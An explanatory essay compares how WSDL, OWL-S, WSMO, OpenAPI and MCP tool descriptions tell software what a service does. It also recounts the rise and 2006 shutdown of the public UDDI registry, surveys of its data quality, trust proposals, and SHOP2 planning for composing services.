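# Semantic Web Services and Language Model Agents: What Happens When Software Combines Tools from Their Descriptions

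## How a program can learn what a service does

A web service is a program that other programs can call over the web. For example, an airline runs one so that travel sites can sell its seats. Callers do not see the service's code, so they rely on its service description, which is whatever the provider publishes to help others use it. For most of the web's history, the reader of this description has been a programmer, who works out what the service does and writes code to call it.

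A semantic web service is a web service whose description states the service's meaning in formal logic, so that software can interpret it instead of a person. The description uses terms from an ontology, a formal, shared definition of a subject's terms and how they relate. From about 2001 to 2008, researchers in the United States and Europe designed languages for these descriptions and built programs to reason over them. The aim was for a user to state a goal and a software agent to find, combine and run the right services. Industry hardly adopted the idea. Language model agents, in which a language model chooses the calls, now attempt the same task using API specifications and short texts in plain language.

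### Four tasks in one trip

Suppose a traveller asks a program to book a flight to Vienna and a hotel there for three nights. The program needs a description of each service it might use. It then still has to choose services, combine them and make sure they can use each other's data.

Discovery means finding a service that fits a need. *OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a user who wants to buy a plane ticket between two cities with a certain credit card. A person can manage this with a search engine and some reading. For a program, the usual design includes a registry, a searchable catalogue in which providers list their services. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran public registries under a standard called UDDI. *On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services* (Polleres, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern as publish, find, invoke: the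 provider publishes a description to the registry, and the requester finds it there and then calls the provider directly. Matching is difficult because the two sides may use different words. A traveller's program may request "accommodation" when the hotel has listed "rooms". If both sides use an ontology in which every hotel room is a kind of accommodation, a reasoning program can work out that the listing fits.

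Composition means combining several services to reach a goal that none of them reaches alone. *Web Service Composition* (Srivastava and Koehler, 2003) describes a travel agency that sends flight and hotel requests to two outside services, which work independently and may answer in either order. If both succeed, the agency confirms the trip. If one fails, the agency has to tell the other to hold its reservation and then ask the customer to revise the plan. Engineers call this orchestration because one program directs all the calls, unlike in choreography, where the services deal with each other as peers.

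In industry, engineers wrote the agency's logic by hand in flow languages such as BPEL. The semantic web researchers wanted software to derive it using planning algorithms, which search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Srivastava and Koehler, both at IBM, argued that businesses seldom write down their goals in a form a planner could use. Business process models describe how documents move from step to step but leave the purpose implicit.

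Mediation means resolving differences of format, vocabulary or message order between services. The airline may write the arrival date as 04/10, meaning 4 October, while the hotel expects the month first. One may price in euros and the other in dollars. The hotel may require an availability check before any booking, a step the airline does not have. In ordinary web service projects, programmers coded these conversions by hand for each pair of services.

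### WSDL

The hotel half of the trip is enough to compare the formats a provider can use to describe a service. *Web Services Description Language (WSDL) Version 2.0 Part 0* (Booth and Liu, 2007) uses a fictional Hotel GreatH, whose service has one operation to check availability and another to make a reservation. It gives code only for the availability check. The fragments below describe the reservation operation in four formats. They are abridged sketches that omit much of the wrapping a working file needs.

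WSDL is the XML language that states a web service's operations and message formats, but not what they mean.

```xml
<xs:complexType name="tMakeReservation">
  <xs:sequence>
    <xs:element name="guestName"    type="xs:string"/>
    <xs:element name="checkInDate"  type="xs:date"/>
    <xs:element name="nights"       type="xs:positiveInteger"/>
    <xs:element name="cardNumber"   type="xs:string"/>
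  </xs:sequence>
</xs:complexType>

<operation name="opMakeReservation">
  <input    element="makeReservation"/>
  <output   element="makeReservationResponse"/>
  <outfault ref="invalidCreditCardFault"/>
</operation>
```

A program can use these lines to generate a correctly formed request and check the form of the reply. Other parts of the file specify the transport protocol and the address. But the name `opMakeReservation` is an arbitrary string to the program, which would work the same way if the hotel had named the operation `op17`.

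In Booth and Liu's example, a service that checks hotel availability returns a room rate in US dollars, or zero if no room is available. The WSDL file describes this reply only as a floating-point number, so a program with nothing but the file could mistake a sold-out hotel for one with a room that costs nothing.

The primer calls a WSDL document "inherently only a partial description of a service" and leaves the purpose of the service, the meanings of messages and the order of operations to separate documentation. In *Web Service Semantics*, Akkiraju, Farrell and colleagues (2005) likewise complain that the language cannot represent a service's requirements or capabilities. WSDL 2.0 does have one marker about an operation's consequences. A provider can flag an operation as safe, which means that calling it puts the client under no obligation, such as an agreement to buy. The availability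 check has this flag. A reservation should not, so a cautious program could treat the missing flag as a warning, but it would not learn what the traveller might be committing to.

### OWL-S and WSMO

OWL-S, originally called DAML-S, is the best-known ontology for describing web services. An OWL-S description has three parts. The profile describes what the service does so that clients can find it. The process model describes the steps a client follows to use it. The grounding maps each step to concrete messages, normally by pointing to an operation in a WSDL file, so providers who adopted OWL-S kept using WSDL.

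```xml
<!-- profile: what the service does -->
<profile:serviceCategory rdf:resource="#HotelReservation"/>

<!-- process model: how to use it -->
<process:AtomicProcess rdf:ID="MakeReservation">
  <process:hasInput  rdf:resource="#CardNumber"/>
  <process:hasOutput rdf:resource="#ConfirmationNumber"/>
  <process:hasPrecondition> valid(Card) and not overdrawn(Card)
  </process:hasPrecondition>
  <process:hasResult> reserved(Room, Guest) and charged(Card, Price)
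  </process:hasResult>
</process:AtomicProcess>

<!-- grounding: how to reach it -->
<grounding:wsdlOperation rdf:resource="#opMakeReservation"/>
```

The description improves on WSDL by stating preconditions, which must be true before a service is called, and effects, which the call makes true or false. Martin and colleagues distinguish these from inputs and outputs. A card number is an input because it is information the client sends. The card must also exist and not be overdrawn. These are preconditions, facts about the world that sending the number does not establish. The confirmation number is an output, and the charge to the card is an effect. A program that reads this description can know before it calls the service that the call will charge the card.

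The process model also specifies the order of operations, which a plain list of them would not. In the DAML-S description of a fictional airline, Bravo Air, booking a flight is a sequence of three processes: give the desired flight details, select an available flight, and book it.

All this made OWL-S complex. As Klusch points out in *Semantic Web Service Description*, OWL, the logic-based language underneath, can describe static facts but not time or change. Providers therefore had to write preconditions and effects in another logical language and embed them as literal text, which standard parsers skip and only OWL-S software interprets. Klusch adds that the official documents did not define the formal semantics of the process model. For every service, somebody also had to write the formulas and agree with everybody else on what `reserved` and `charged` mean.

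The main European framework was WSMO, the Web Service Modeling Ontology. Its four components are ontologies, services, goals and mediators. A goal is a formal description of what the user wants, written in the same language as the services so that software can compare the two. Mediators are separate, reusable parts that reconcile one ontology, goal or service with another, whereas OWL-S treats a mediator as an ordinary service. WSMO also draws finer distinctions among conditions. Klusch reproduces a description of a ticket service for trips that start in Austria. Its precondition, which concerns information, is that the request contains a name and card details, and its assumption, which concerns the world, is that the card is valid and of one of two accepted brands. The postcondition is the reservation the client receives, and the effect is the charge to the card.

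### OpenAPI

An OpenAPI specification is a machine-readable file that lists a web API's operations and parameters, with explanatory text. The OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0* describes the format as a way for humans and computers to discover and understand an API.

```json
"/reservations": {
  "post": {
    "operationId": "makeReservation",
    "summary": "Book a room and charge the guest's card",
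    "requestBody": { "content": { "application/json": { "schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "checkInDate": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
        "cardNumber":  { "type": "string",
                         "description": "Card to charge for the stay" }
      } } } } },
    "responses": { "201": { "description": "Reservation confirmed" } }
  }
}
```

The formal part of the specification gives the caller about what WSDL did: where to send the request, which fields it needs and what comes back. The text beside the fields is informal, and the provider can write almost anything there. In an example from Redocly, a company that publishes documentation for the format, an operation on a pet store has a one-line summary, and its `petId` parameter has a short note on what the identifier is for. A developer, or now a language model, can learn from such notes what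 WSDL left to a separate manual. But the format does not enforce them. In the hotel's file, the charge to the card appears only in the summary and in the note on the card number, and the specification would still be valid if the provider deleted both.

### MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets servers offer tools to language model agents. A tool is a function that an agent can call. The agent learns what the tool does from its name, parameter schema and text description.

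```json
{
  "name": "make_reservation",
  "description": "Book a hotel room for the given dates",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "checkInDate": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
      "cardNumber":  { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["checkInDate", "cardNumber"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "idempotentHint": false }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a specification page, describes how a model uses a tool. The client, the application that hosts the model, requests a list of tools from a server. The model selects one and supplies the arguments, the client sends the call, and the result goes back to the model. One English sentence in the tool's definition now serves the purpose for which OWL-S used a profile and a process model. Language models have made this text description the main field. OWL-S profiles had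 a field for one too, but Martin and colleagues put it among the information "unlikely to be automatically processed".

Preconditions have no field of their own. The provider can put them in the text, but otherwise the model may discover them only when a call fails. The specification's sample error message rejects a departure date because it is in the past, and clients should pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This works well for a wrong date but poorly for a non-refundable booking, because the model may not learn of the restriction until after it has booked.

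A provider can describe a tool's effects with four optional hints, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reviewed in a March 2026 post. They cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is harmless, and whether the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties. The hint about repeated calls matters for hotels, since an agent that retries after a lost reply may book two rooms. None of the hints covers payment. A reservation adds a record and need not delete anything, so a hotel could truthfully mark its booking tool as non-destructive even though it charges the guest's card. Many servers omit the hints, in which case the defaults are pessimistic, though clients vary in how strictly they apply them.

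A booking that takes several calls also depends on the model to keep track of the order, because the current version of the protocol has no sessions. A server that holds an unfinished order returns an identifier, and the model has to pass it back with the next call. The specification recommends stating in the description text how long the server will hold the order.

Travel is still a common example. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation illustrates tools with a flight search that takes an origin, a destination and a date. The protocol is also used for travel in practice. Booking.com's developer guide, *Build a custom integration*, directs partners to a working MCP server.

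The four formats differ mainly in where they put the things that a message schema cannot hold:

| | WSDL | OWL-S | OpenAPI | MCP tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the request | Schema | Ontology classes, tied to WSDL | Schema | Schema |
| What must hold before the call | Separate documentation | Logical formula | Text | Text, or an error afterwards |
| What the call changes | "Safe" flag only | Logical formula | Text | Text and optional hints |
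| Order of calls | Separate documentation or a flow file | Process model | Mostly text | Text |

### From 2001 to 2026

In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila published "The Semantic Web", an article in *Scientific American* in which software agents run errands for a family. One agent looks up a mother's prescribed treatment and searches within 20 miles of her home for well-rated providers that her insurance covers. In the passage, which Polleres and colleagues quote in their slides, the ratings come from "trusted rating services", and the story takes these services for granted. McIlraith, Son and Zeng applied the idea to web services in a paper the same year, and Küster, König-Ries and Klusch, in *Evaluating Semantic Web Service Technologies*, credit that paper with introducing semantic web services.

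Public funding for this research followed. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid many of the people behind OWL-S through its DAML programme. Küster and colleagues count at least 20 projects on semantic services under the EU's sixth framework programme alone, with combined funding of more than 70 million euros.

Both camps then sought the backing of W3C, the body that sets web standards. Nine organisations, among them Nokia, Toshiba and Stanford University, submitted OWL-S in November 2004 and proposed it as input for a new working group on semantic web services (W3C, 2004). De Bruijn, Bussler and colleagues (2005) submitted the European framework, *Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO)*, in June 2005. Such a submission puts a document up for discussion and implies no endorsement. W3C replied coolly to WSMO, saying that the work had gone on "in isolation of the W3C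 standards" and did not connect to WSDL (quoted in Klusch). In August 2007 W3C instead adopted the far more modest SAWSDL, which lets a provider attach pointers from a WSDL file to concepts in an outside ontology. SAWSDL has no place for preconditions or effects and no formal semantics of its own.

Active work on OWL-S and WSMO ended around 2008. Polleres and colleagues blame the effort of writing formal descriptions. In their account, the resulting shortage left registries and reasoning programs with little to work on and gave other providers little reason to join in. Polleres was an editor of the WSMO submission, so this is a participant's account, though an unflattering one. Developers, meanwhile, moved to simpler web APIs, which commonly exchange short JSON messages over ordinary HTTP. One possible reason, according to the slides, is that SOAP, the XML messaging protocol usually used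 with WSDL, carried too much overhead. That explanation is thin, but it is consistent with the spread of formats that required less work from providers.

MCP requires even less. Anthropic published it in November 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems, and Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the July 2026 version as a break with earlier ones. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, downloads of the main software kits had by then reached nearly half a billion a month. Automated builds probably account for many of those, but OWL-S and WSMO were never used outside research on a comparable scale. Polleres and colleagues accept that language models have automated discovery, composition and mediation to a degree that earlier methods did not. They see lost transparency as the drawback, because it is hard to inspect why a model picks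 one tool over a similar one.

### Three questions

Whatever format the provider uses, the calling program acts on a description that someone else wrote, so the same three questions apply to every such system, old or new.

Formal logic does not settle whether a service's description is true. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that an OWL-S profile and process model can contradict each other and still be valid. Their hypothetical example is a service that advertises itself as a travel agent but asks for book titles and ISBN numbers. That failure is quickly noticed. Klusch mentions one that is harder to notice, in which a service fits its description in general but cannot deliver in a particular case, as when a hotel that sells rooms has none left for the traveller's dates. MCP has no mechanism that links the sentence in the `description` field to the program behind it, and researchers have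 since begun to check whether the two match.

A program also needs a reason to trust a service's description. Booth and Liu expected that a client might get a WSDL file from anywhere, and recommended that the file's identifying address lead to an authoritative copy on the provider's site. This establishes who wrote the description, but a dishonest provider can still publish a false one. The OWL-S submission allows for services that are "unreliable, sluggish, or even malevolent". It lets providers publish a quality rating and leaves requesters to verify it. MCP requires clients to treat a tool's hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the maintainers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The maintainers write that, in practice, most clients treat a server as trusted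 once it is installed and draw no further distinctions.

A call's side effects are the changes it causes beyond returning an answer, whether or not the description mentions them. The hotel's reservation call charges a card, and it may also set a deadline for cancelling without a fee, send the guest an email or pass an address to a marketing partner. OWL-S gave providers a place to declare such effects but could not compel them to do so. Its documentation even discusses how a bookseller might deliberately leave functions out of its profile to discourage visitors who only browse. The description "Book a hotel room for the given dates" mentions none of the hotel's side effects, so an agent that has read only that will have to find out what it has agreed to if the traveller's flight is cancelled.

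## Public service registries, 2000 to 2006

A program can use a service's description only if it can find the description. To help with this, Microsoft, IBM and Ariba, a seller of purchasing software, announced Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI) on 6 September 2000. It would be a single free directory where any company could list its services and anyone could search for them. In its launch statement, *UDDI* (2000), Microsoft expected the directory to go a long way towards letting a buyer's purchasing program complete a sale with a seller's software "without any human intervention".

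The semantic web researchers wanted much the same result, but under their approach providers had to describe their services in formal logic. UDDI required only names, categories and links, so its history is a fair test of how much providers would publish when they had to supply very little.

### The design

The launch statement compares the registry to a telephone directory with three kinds of pages. White pages give a company's name and contact details. Yellow pages place it in standard classifications by trade or region. Green pages hold the technical information another company's software needs to deal with it. According to Norman Judah of Microsoft, online marketplaces of the time offered nothing beyond the yellow pages, and a buyer still had to ask the seller how to do business.

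An entry for the fictional Hotel GreatH might look like this shortened sketch, which follows the sample in Microsoft's *UDDI Specification Index Page*.

```xml
<businessEntity businessKey="...">
  <name>Hotel GreatH</name>
  <description>Hotel with online reservations</description>
  <businessServices>
    <businessService serviceKey="...">
      <name>Room reservations</name>
      <bindingTemplates>
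        <bindingTemplate bindingKey="...">
          <accessPoint URLType="https">(address to call)</accessPoint>
          <tModelInstanceDetails>
            <tModelInstanceInfo tModelKey="..."/>
          </tModelInstanceDetails>
        </bindingTemplate>
      </bindingTemplates>
    </businessService>
  </businessServices>
  <categoryBag>
    <keyedReference keyName="Hotels" keyValue="..."/>
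  </categoryBag>
</businessEntity>
```

The name and description belong to the white pages, the category code to the yellow pages, and the address and `tModelKey` to the green pages. A tModel, or technical model, is a separate entry that represents an interface and links to its WSDL file. The file is stored outside the registry, on a server that someone has to keep running.

The hotel published its entry through an account with one of the companies that ran the registry. The operators regularly copied new entries to one another, so a listing at IBM also appeared at Microsoft. A travel agency's program searched for the hotel by name, category or tModel and then requested the full entry. It then fetched the WSDL file and called the hotel's service directly, so the registry had no record of whether the call worked.

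Searching by tModel came closest to the automation described in the launch statement. If many hotels had agreed on one reservation interface and listed themselves under its key, an agency could have written one client program and had it look up every hotel that supported the interface. This kind of search finds new providers for an interface the programmer already knows. The entry for an unfamiliar service had a line or two of English, which no program of the time could act on, and no fields for preconditions or effects.

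The public registry left its test phase on 2 May 2001 with IBM and Microsoft as operators. Microsoft's *UDDI Business Registry Goes Live* (2001) names Hewlett-Packard as a third, due by the end of that year. By July 2002 Hewlett-Packard was no longer listed. The Stencil Group's *The Evolution of UDDI* (2002), a white paper for the UDDI consortium, lists IBM, Microsoft, SAP and NTT Communications of Japan as the operators. NTT opened its node that October. Its press release, *NTT Com to Launch Asia's First UDDI Registry on October 9* (2002), reports that the other three nodes held entries for more than 10,000 companies and about 7,000 web services.

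### What the listings were like

Nobody vetted the directory's entries, and within seven weeks of the launch Gladwin (2001), in *Weak security taints directory* for *Computerworld*, had found fake firms and false links. A "Loud Speakers Inc." of California listed juju beads for "warding off evil spirits" as its web service, and the entry for Oracle led to a pornography site. Some real companies hardly knew they were in the directory. The vice president of an accounting firm did not remember registering. A seafood wholesaler in Florida had agreed to join after an email from IBM, although he had a one-page website and did not think he offered web services. Darryl Plummer, an analyst at Gartner, defended the lack of checks, saying that heavy controls would have stopped the directory from taking off. Open registries of MCP tools face the same trade-off between vetting and growth.

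Dead entries did more damage than pranks, which are easy to spot. Kim and Rosu, in *A Survey of Public Web Services* (2004), downloaded the registry's contents every week from August 2003 to January 2004 and found about 1,200 registered web services. For roughly 67% of these, they could not retrieve a WSDL file, so a program would have had no way to work out what message to send. Many of the files they did retrieve lacked mandatory elements or contained syntax errors. About 16% of the services with a file were down when they tried them. These rates imply that a program could have called some 330 services, in a registry that had been open to the public for more than two years. Over the six months, the number of registrations rose slightly, while the number with a retrievable file fell slightly.

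Working services were also hard to find. In *Web Service Discovery* (2006), Bachlechner, Lausen and colleagues compared the public registry with other ways to search for services. The registry's keyword search looked only at names, so users had to know roughly what a service was called before looking for it. Bachlechner and colleagues judged that searching the descriptions as well would not have helped much, because most of them were too poor. The registry also did not show whether a service was still running.

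### Fan and Kambhampati's snapshot

*A Snapshot of Public Web Service* (Fan and Kambhampati, 2005) gives the most detailed count, based on a survey of public services in June 2004. Kambhampati specialized in automated planning, the technique that many researchers expected to make composition work, so he had good reason to find out which services were available to compose. The two found the UDDI entries so poor that they crawled five other web service directories instead.

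The directories held 2,432 entries, of which 1,544 gave an address that could plausibly belong to a WSDL file. Fan and Kambhampati removed invalid files and duplicates, which left 640 services, about a quarter of the original list. Kim and Rosu had obtained a file for about a third of their registrations, without removing duplicates. The specialised directories therefore seem to have been bigger than the public registry but not much cleaner.

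About 84% of the services only looked up data or converted it from one form to another. Two years earlier, Dan Brickley of W3C had noticed the same pattern while browsing XMethods, a popular directory. His message to a W3C mailing list (Brickley, 2002) lists services for lottery results by region and date, weather by zip code, book data by ISBN, telephone codes by city and searches of Shakespeare's texts. He suspected that many were thin wrappers around database queries. He also wanted to know how each service distinguished a search that found nothing from one that had failed, but he could not learn this from the WSDL files. A hotel service that returns a rate of zero when the hotel is sold out creates the same problem.

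Lookups are easier to compose because they change nothing in the world. The Vienna trip is hard because one booking may succeed while the other fails, and OWL-S included preconditions and effects so that a planner could handle such cases. Composing lookups only requires passing the output of one service to another, such as from a postcode finder to a weather service. Fan and Kambhampati found no composition of more than two operations, and a programmer can connect two lookups by hand in less time than it takes to describe either of them in logic.

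Their other main finding was that keyword search worked well when the service descriptions were long enough. But more than 80% of the services had fewer than 50 words of description, and almost half had no text on any of their operations. Most public services were therefore hard to discover because their providers had written so little about them, and a more powerful matching method would have had little to match. Formal descriptions could in principle have supplied the missing information, but the same providers would have had to write them. Companies that did not write 50 words of English about their services were unlikely to write formulas about them, and few ever did.

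Fan and Kambhampati caution that services inside companies may have been different. The Stencil Group had already used that argument to defend UDDI in 2002, when it called complaints about the sparse public listings "specious" because most web services ran inside organisations or between established partners. The argument is reasonable, since a firm risks far more by letting strangers place orders than by letting them look up zip codes. A survey of public services will therefore tend to miss services whose use has consequences.

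Most private services were not in UDDI either. According to a Gartner note of February 2005, excerpted in Cover Pages' *Universal Description, Discovery, and Integration (UDDI)*, under 10% of businesses used UDDI for their own service registries. That figure shows little about how many internal services existed or what they did. But even a large number would have been of limited help to the semantic web researchers, because a programmer who does not understand an internal service can ask the colleague who wrote it, while the researchers' agent was supposed to deal with unfamiliar providers.

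By 2006, Bachlechner and colleagues at the Digital Enterprise Research Institute in Innsbruck had complained that most papers on discovery offered "yet another illustration for an arbitrary logical framework" rather than anything that fitted practical conditions. One of them, Dieter Fensel, had co-written the framework from which WSMO grew. They surveyed the public registry, eight specialised portals and two general search engines, Google and Baidu. Google had by far the best coverage because it indexed WSDL files wherever they were, but its results mixed working services with abandoned ones and test examples, and its link-based ranking did not work for WSDL files. They recommended starting with simple text retrieval and adding standard vocabularies, such as the product classification eClass, later. They reserved rich formal frameworks mainly for semi-closed networks of partners, where they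 thought full automation was possible.

### The shutdown

The public registry closed on 12 January 2006. Its acting managing director, Andrew Hately of IBM (2005), told the UDDI standards committee on 15 December 2005 that IBM, Microsoft and SAP would discontinue it. Microsoft emailed everyone who had published on its node, and Search Engine Watch's *UDDI Business Registry Closing* (2005) reprints the email, which gives the same closing date.

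IBM, Microsoft and SAP presented the closure as a success. Their joint FAQ, *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition* (2005), says that the registry's primary goal had been to prove the UDDI specifications through a public implementation, and that "this goal was met and far exceeded". In a separate statement, quoted in Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort*, IBM added that mature standards and a good supply of products made hosting the registry "no longer necessary".

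This is partly true. The operators kept several independent implementations synchronized for five years, and UDDI became a formal standard with support in many products. Testing had been one of the project's aims, but it seems unlikely to have been the main one, since the launch statement had presented the registry as a way for sellers to reach new buyers and Microsoft had announced "production-class operations" in 2001. One committee member replied to Hately that a global directory had been among UDDI's goals, "not just an API for private registries".

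The joint notice also mentions "over 50,000 replicated entries", far more than NTT's 7,000 services or Kim and Rosu's 1,200, but the three figures probably count different things. Companies and tModels are also entries, and UDDI accepted services of any kind, including non-electronic ones. Neither of the two larger figures indicates how many services a program could have called.

Two other explanations are more convincing than the official one. *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a post on Microsoft's developer site, calls the registry a tragedy of the commons. It had no direct funding, so nobody checked quality or removed old entries, and low-quality data piled up. The writer guessed that any future public registries would charge a fee and guarantee their listings. Jason Bloomberg, a ZapThink analyst quoted in Computerwoche, thought the original idea was mistaken. Companies were supposed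 to publish how they wanted to deal with others so that strangers could start doing business with them on that basis, but in practice "there's always a human element". Better maintenance would have fixed the poor data but not removed the need for human involvement.

The service had already been getting worse for new users. In *Is the UBR dead?*, part of the committee's mailing list thread on the closure, Matthew Dovey complained that all the nodes had been broken when he last tried them. Rob Kochman of Microsoft replied that he had just opened a test account without trouble and that the company meant to provide full service until the closure, and asked what Dovey meant. Dovey answered that Microsoft's version 3 node had crashed when he added a company. IBM's form had accepted only American addresses, so he had listed Oxford as being in Alabama, and the node had then refused his login. SAP's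 nodes had returned connection and certificate errors.

SAP's node may have outlived the shared registry. In *Is the UBR dead?*, Munter, a program manager at Intel, understood from that day's emails that SAP was keeping the node running. The joint notice is consistent with this, since it discontinues only the common registry and refers questions about other public UDDI sites to each company. NTT is not a party to the notice.

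### Proposals for trust

Even if the registry had been full of working services with good descriptions, a travel program would still have needed a reason to send a card number to a hotel it knew only from a listing. People in the project saw this problem from the start. In Microsoft's launch statement, Keith Teare, head of the naming company RealNames, argued that the registry needed a neutral third party to establish "trusted identity". The operators did not appoint one, and the proposals of the following years mostly tried to work without one.

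Version 2 of UDDI addressed false claims about who a company was and whom it worked with. As eWeek's *UDDI 2.0 Provides Ties That Bind* explains, a link between two companies became visible only after both had confirmed it. A hotel, for example, could not appear as part of a well-known chain unless the chain agreed. The version also introduced checked taxonomies, which let the registry verify a company's identification number, such as the D-U-N-S number that the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet issues, or its claim to belong to a certain trade. The standard did not specify how the registry would verify them.

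eWeek's *UDDI* mentions certifications and memberships among the relationships that version 2 could display, so a hotel association might have used the same confirmed links to vouch for its members. A caller would have had to decide which associations to trust, and in most cases the certificate would have covered the company rather than the program at a particular address.

Version 3 let publishers digitally sign most parts of an entry, so readers could check who had signed it and whether anyone had altered it since. According to the Stencil Group's white paper, signing was optional and each registry's operator still decided its security policy. A signature is useful when entries move between registries, as UDDI's did, but it does not guarantee that the description is true.

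Reputation schemes instead relied on how a service had behaved. *A View Based Survey on Web services Registries* (Dustdar and Treiber, 2004) lists qualities on which a program might compare services, including performance, cost, the probability that a call succeeds and the correctness of transactions. With numbers for each, software could rank the candidates and choose the best fit, which it could not do from informal text. The numbers were hard to get because a UDDI registry did not see the calls. Scores had to come from the provider, who had an interest in them, or from callers, who might not bother to report or might be competitors in disguise. A new service would also have no record to score.

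Researchers on semantic services also proposed security and privacy annotations. The provider states in formal terms which login and encryption methods it supports and what it does with personal data, and the client's software compares this with the user's own policy. A traveller could rule out hotels that pass addresses to marketers, provided the hotels described their practices accurately.

WS-Security, which became an OASIS standard in 2004, specifies how to sign and encrypt parts of a SOAP message. A hotel can then verify that a booking request came from a particular travel agency, and no intermediary can read the traveller's card number. The standard protects two parties who have already decided to deal with each other against outsiders, but it does not protect the traveller from the hotel.

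Vendors built WS-Security widely into their products. Version 2 of UDDI went live on the public registry in 2002, and KMWorld (2002) relayed the consortium's claim that it made users more confident that the businesses they found there were legitimate. In March 2004, a contributor to UDDI's own promotion list praised the operators in *Production UDDI?* for keeping the registry running but warned that its data "cannot be trusted", partly because so many people used it to publish test entries. *Web Services Group Releases UDDI V.3* (Boulton, 2003) reported that signatures reached the operators' test nodes in August 2003. The committee member who answered Hately said the version 3 registry never really made it out of beta.

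Cory Doctorow, a technology writer, had predicted much of this in August 2001. *Metacrap* (Doctorow, 2001) argues that people will not describe their goods and information in reliable, machine-readable form, although doing so would make tasks such as choosing a hotel room easy. It gives seven reasons. The first is that people lie, because descriptions compete for attention and money and a false one can be profitable. People are also lazy and careless, even when this hurts their own sales. A search of eBay for "plam" found nine listings for misspelt Palm Pilots, which buyers who spelled the name correctly would never see. Nor is any scheme of categories neutral. A maker of small, economical washing machines would put energy consumption at the top of the hierarchy, while a maker of flashy ones would begin with colour.

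The essay is a polemic based on anecdotes, but the surveys strongly support its claims about laziness and carelessness. They provide less support for its claims about lying. The fake entries of 2001 look like jokes, and neither survey contains reports of providers misleading callers for gain. This is weak evidence of honesty, because so little business passed through the public registry that lying would have earned almost nothing, and Doctorow's argument implies that deception grows with the reward.

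He still wanted some metadata, but preferred the kind that nobody writes in order to be found, such as the links Google uses to estimate how much other people value a page. For services, the nearest equivalent was a record of how they behaved when called. Bachlechner and colleagues found that a few portals already offered a modest version of this. StrikeIron and Woogle showed whether each service was active, and BindingPoint gave average response times and let users hide inactive services. Such measurements need no cooperation from the provider and are hard to fake for long. They would reveal within a day that a hotel service had stopped working, but they would not reveal that a service with a half-second response time was charging customers twice.

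## A planner that composed services from OWL-S descriptions

The public registries held few descriptions worth reasoning over, so researchers had to write their own to test automatic composition. In *HTN Planning for Web Service Composition Using SHOP2*, Sirin, Parsia and colleagues (2004) translated OWL-S descriptions into input for SHOP2, an existing planning program, and proved that the plans it found were correct relative to the descriptions.

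The test case is based on the family in the *Scientific American* article. The mother, who has pain and tingling in her legs, needs a prescription filled, two diagnostic tests and a follow-up appointment with her doctor. Her children, Bill and Joan, would like both tests to take place close together, so that only one of them has to drive. If that isn't possible, they would each drive once, on different days. If they planned this by hand, they might have to check every pair of appointment times. They might also book a time for one test, find that they need it for the other, and have to reschedule. A program that works out the whole schedule before it books anything avoids this.

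### From OWL-S to SHOP2

SHOP2, a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner, won one of the top four awards among 14 planners at the 2002 International Planning Competition. An HTN planner receives a task, such as "book a trip", and recipes for breaking tasks into smaller ones. It applies the recipes until only steps that a program can carry out directly remain. A classical planner instead receives a goal, such as "the traveller has a ticket and a room".

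SHOP2 takes as input a triple (S, T, D), where S is the initial state (the facts that are true at the start), T is the list of tasks, and D is the domain, which contains operators and methods. An operator describes a single step by its preconditions, the facts it deletes from the state, and the facts it adds. A method breaks a larger task into subtasks and gives the conditions under which they apply.

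OWL-S process models fit this format well. The translator turns each atomic process, a service that the client calls in one step, into an operator. The process's positive effects become the facts that the operator adds, and its negative effects become the facts that the operator deletes. A composite process, which combines other processes, becomes one or more methods. The translator writes one method with ordered subtasks for a sequence, and a separate method for each option in a choice. An if-then-else becomes one method with two sets of subtasks, and a loop becomes a method that calls itself until its condition fails.

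SHOP2 then works through the task list:

1. Take the first task. If no tasks are left, return the plan.
2. If the task matches an operator, check the operator's preconditions against the current state. If they hold, update the state, add the step to the plan and return to 1.
3. If the task matches a method whose conditions hold, replace the task with the method's subtasks and return to 1.
4. If neither works, go back to the last point where there was another option and try that instead.

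SHOP2 plans steps in the order they will run, so it has the full state before each one. A precondition can therefore include a call to an outside program, such as a web service.

A person has to write the composite processes first, because they are part of the input. In the family's case, somebody had specified that two tests could take place on the same day with one driver or on two days with two drivers. Sirin and colleagues accept that this is closer to specialising prewritten processes than to writing new programs.

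### Queries and bookings

To plan the family's schedule, the program needs to know which appointments are available, but it must not book any while it is still comparing options. McIlraith, Son and Zeng (2001), in *Semantic Web Services*, had already distinguished information-providing services, such as flight information and temperature sensors, from world-altering ones, such as flight-booking programs. Sirin and colleagues made this distinction strict by requiring every atomic process to have either outputs or effects, but not both.

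If a service has only outputs, SHOP2 calls it during planning and adds the answer to its state. If a service has only effects, SHOP2 simulates the call by changing its own copy of the state, and the real call waits until the plan is complete. SHOP2 can therefore backtrack safely, because dropping a simulated booking changes nothing outside the planner. The final plan contains only the calls that change the world.

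Many ordinary services break this rule. For example, the OWL-S sketch of the hotel's reservation service has both an effect (the charge to the card) and an output (the confirmation number). To use it with this translator, somebody would have to omit the confirmation number from the description or split the service in two.

McIlraith and Son (2002), in *Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*, had used the same combination of real queries and simulated bookings. Golog is a logic programming language from the University of Toronto for describing actions and their consequences. In their approach, a programmer writes a generic procedure that leaves some choices open. Their travel procedure books a return flight and a car at the destination, or else a car from home. It then books a hotel, emails the itinerary and updates an expense claim.

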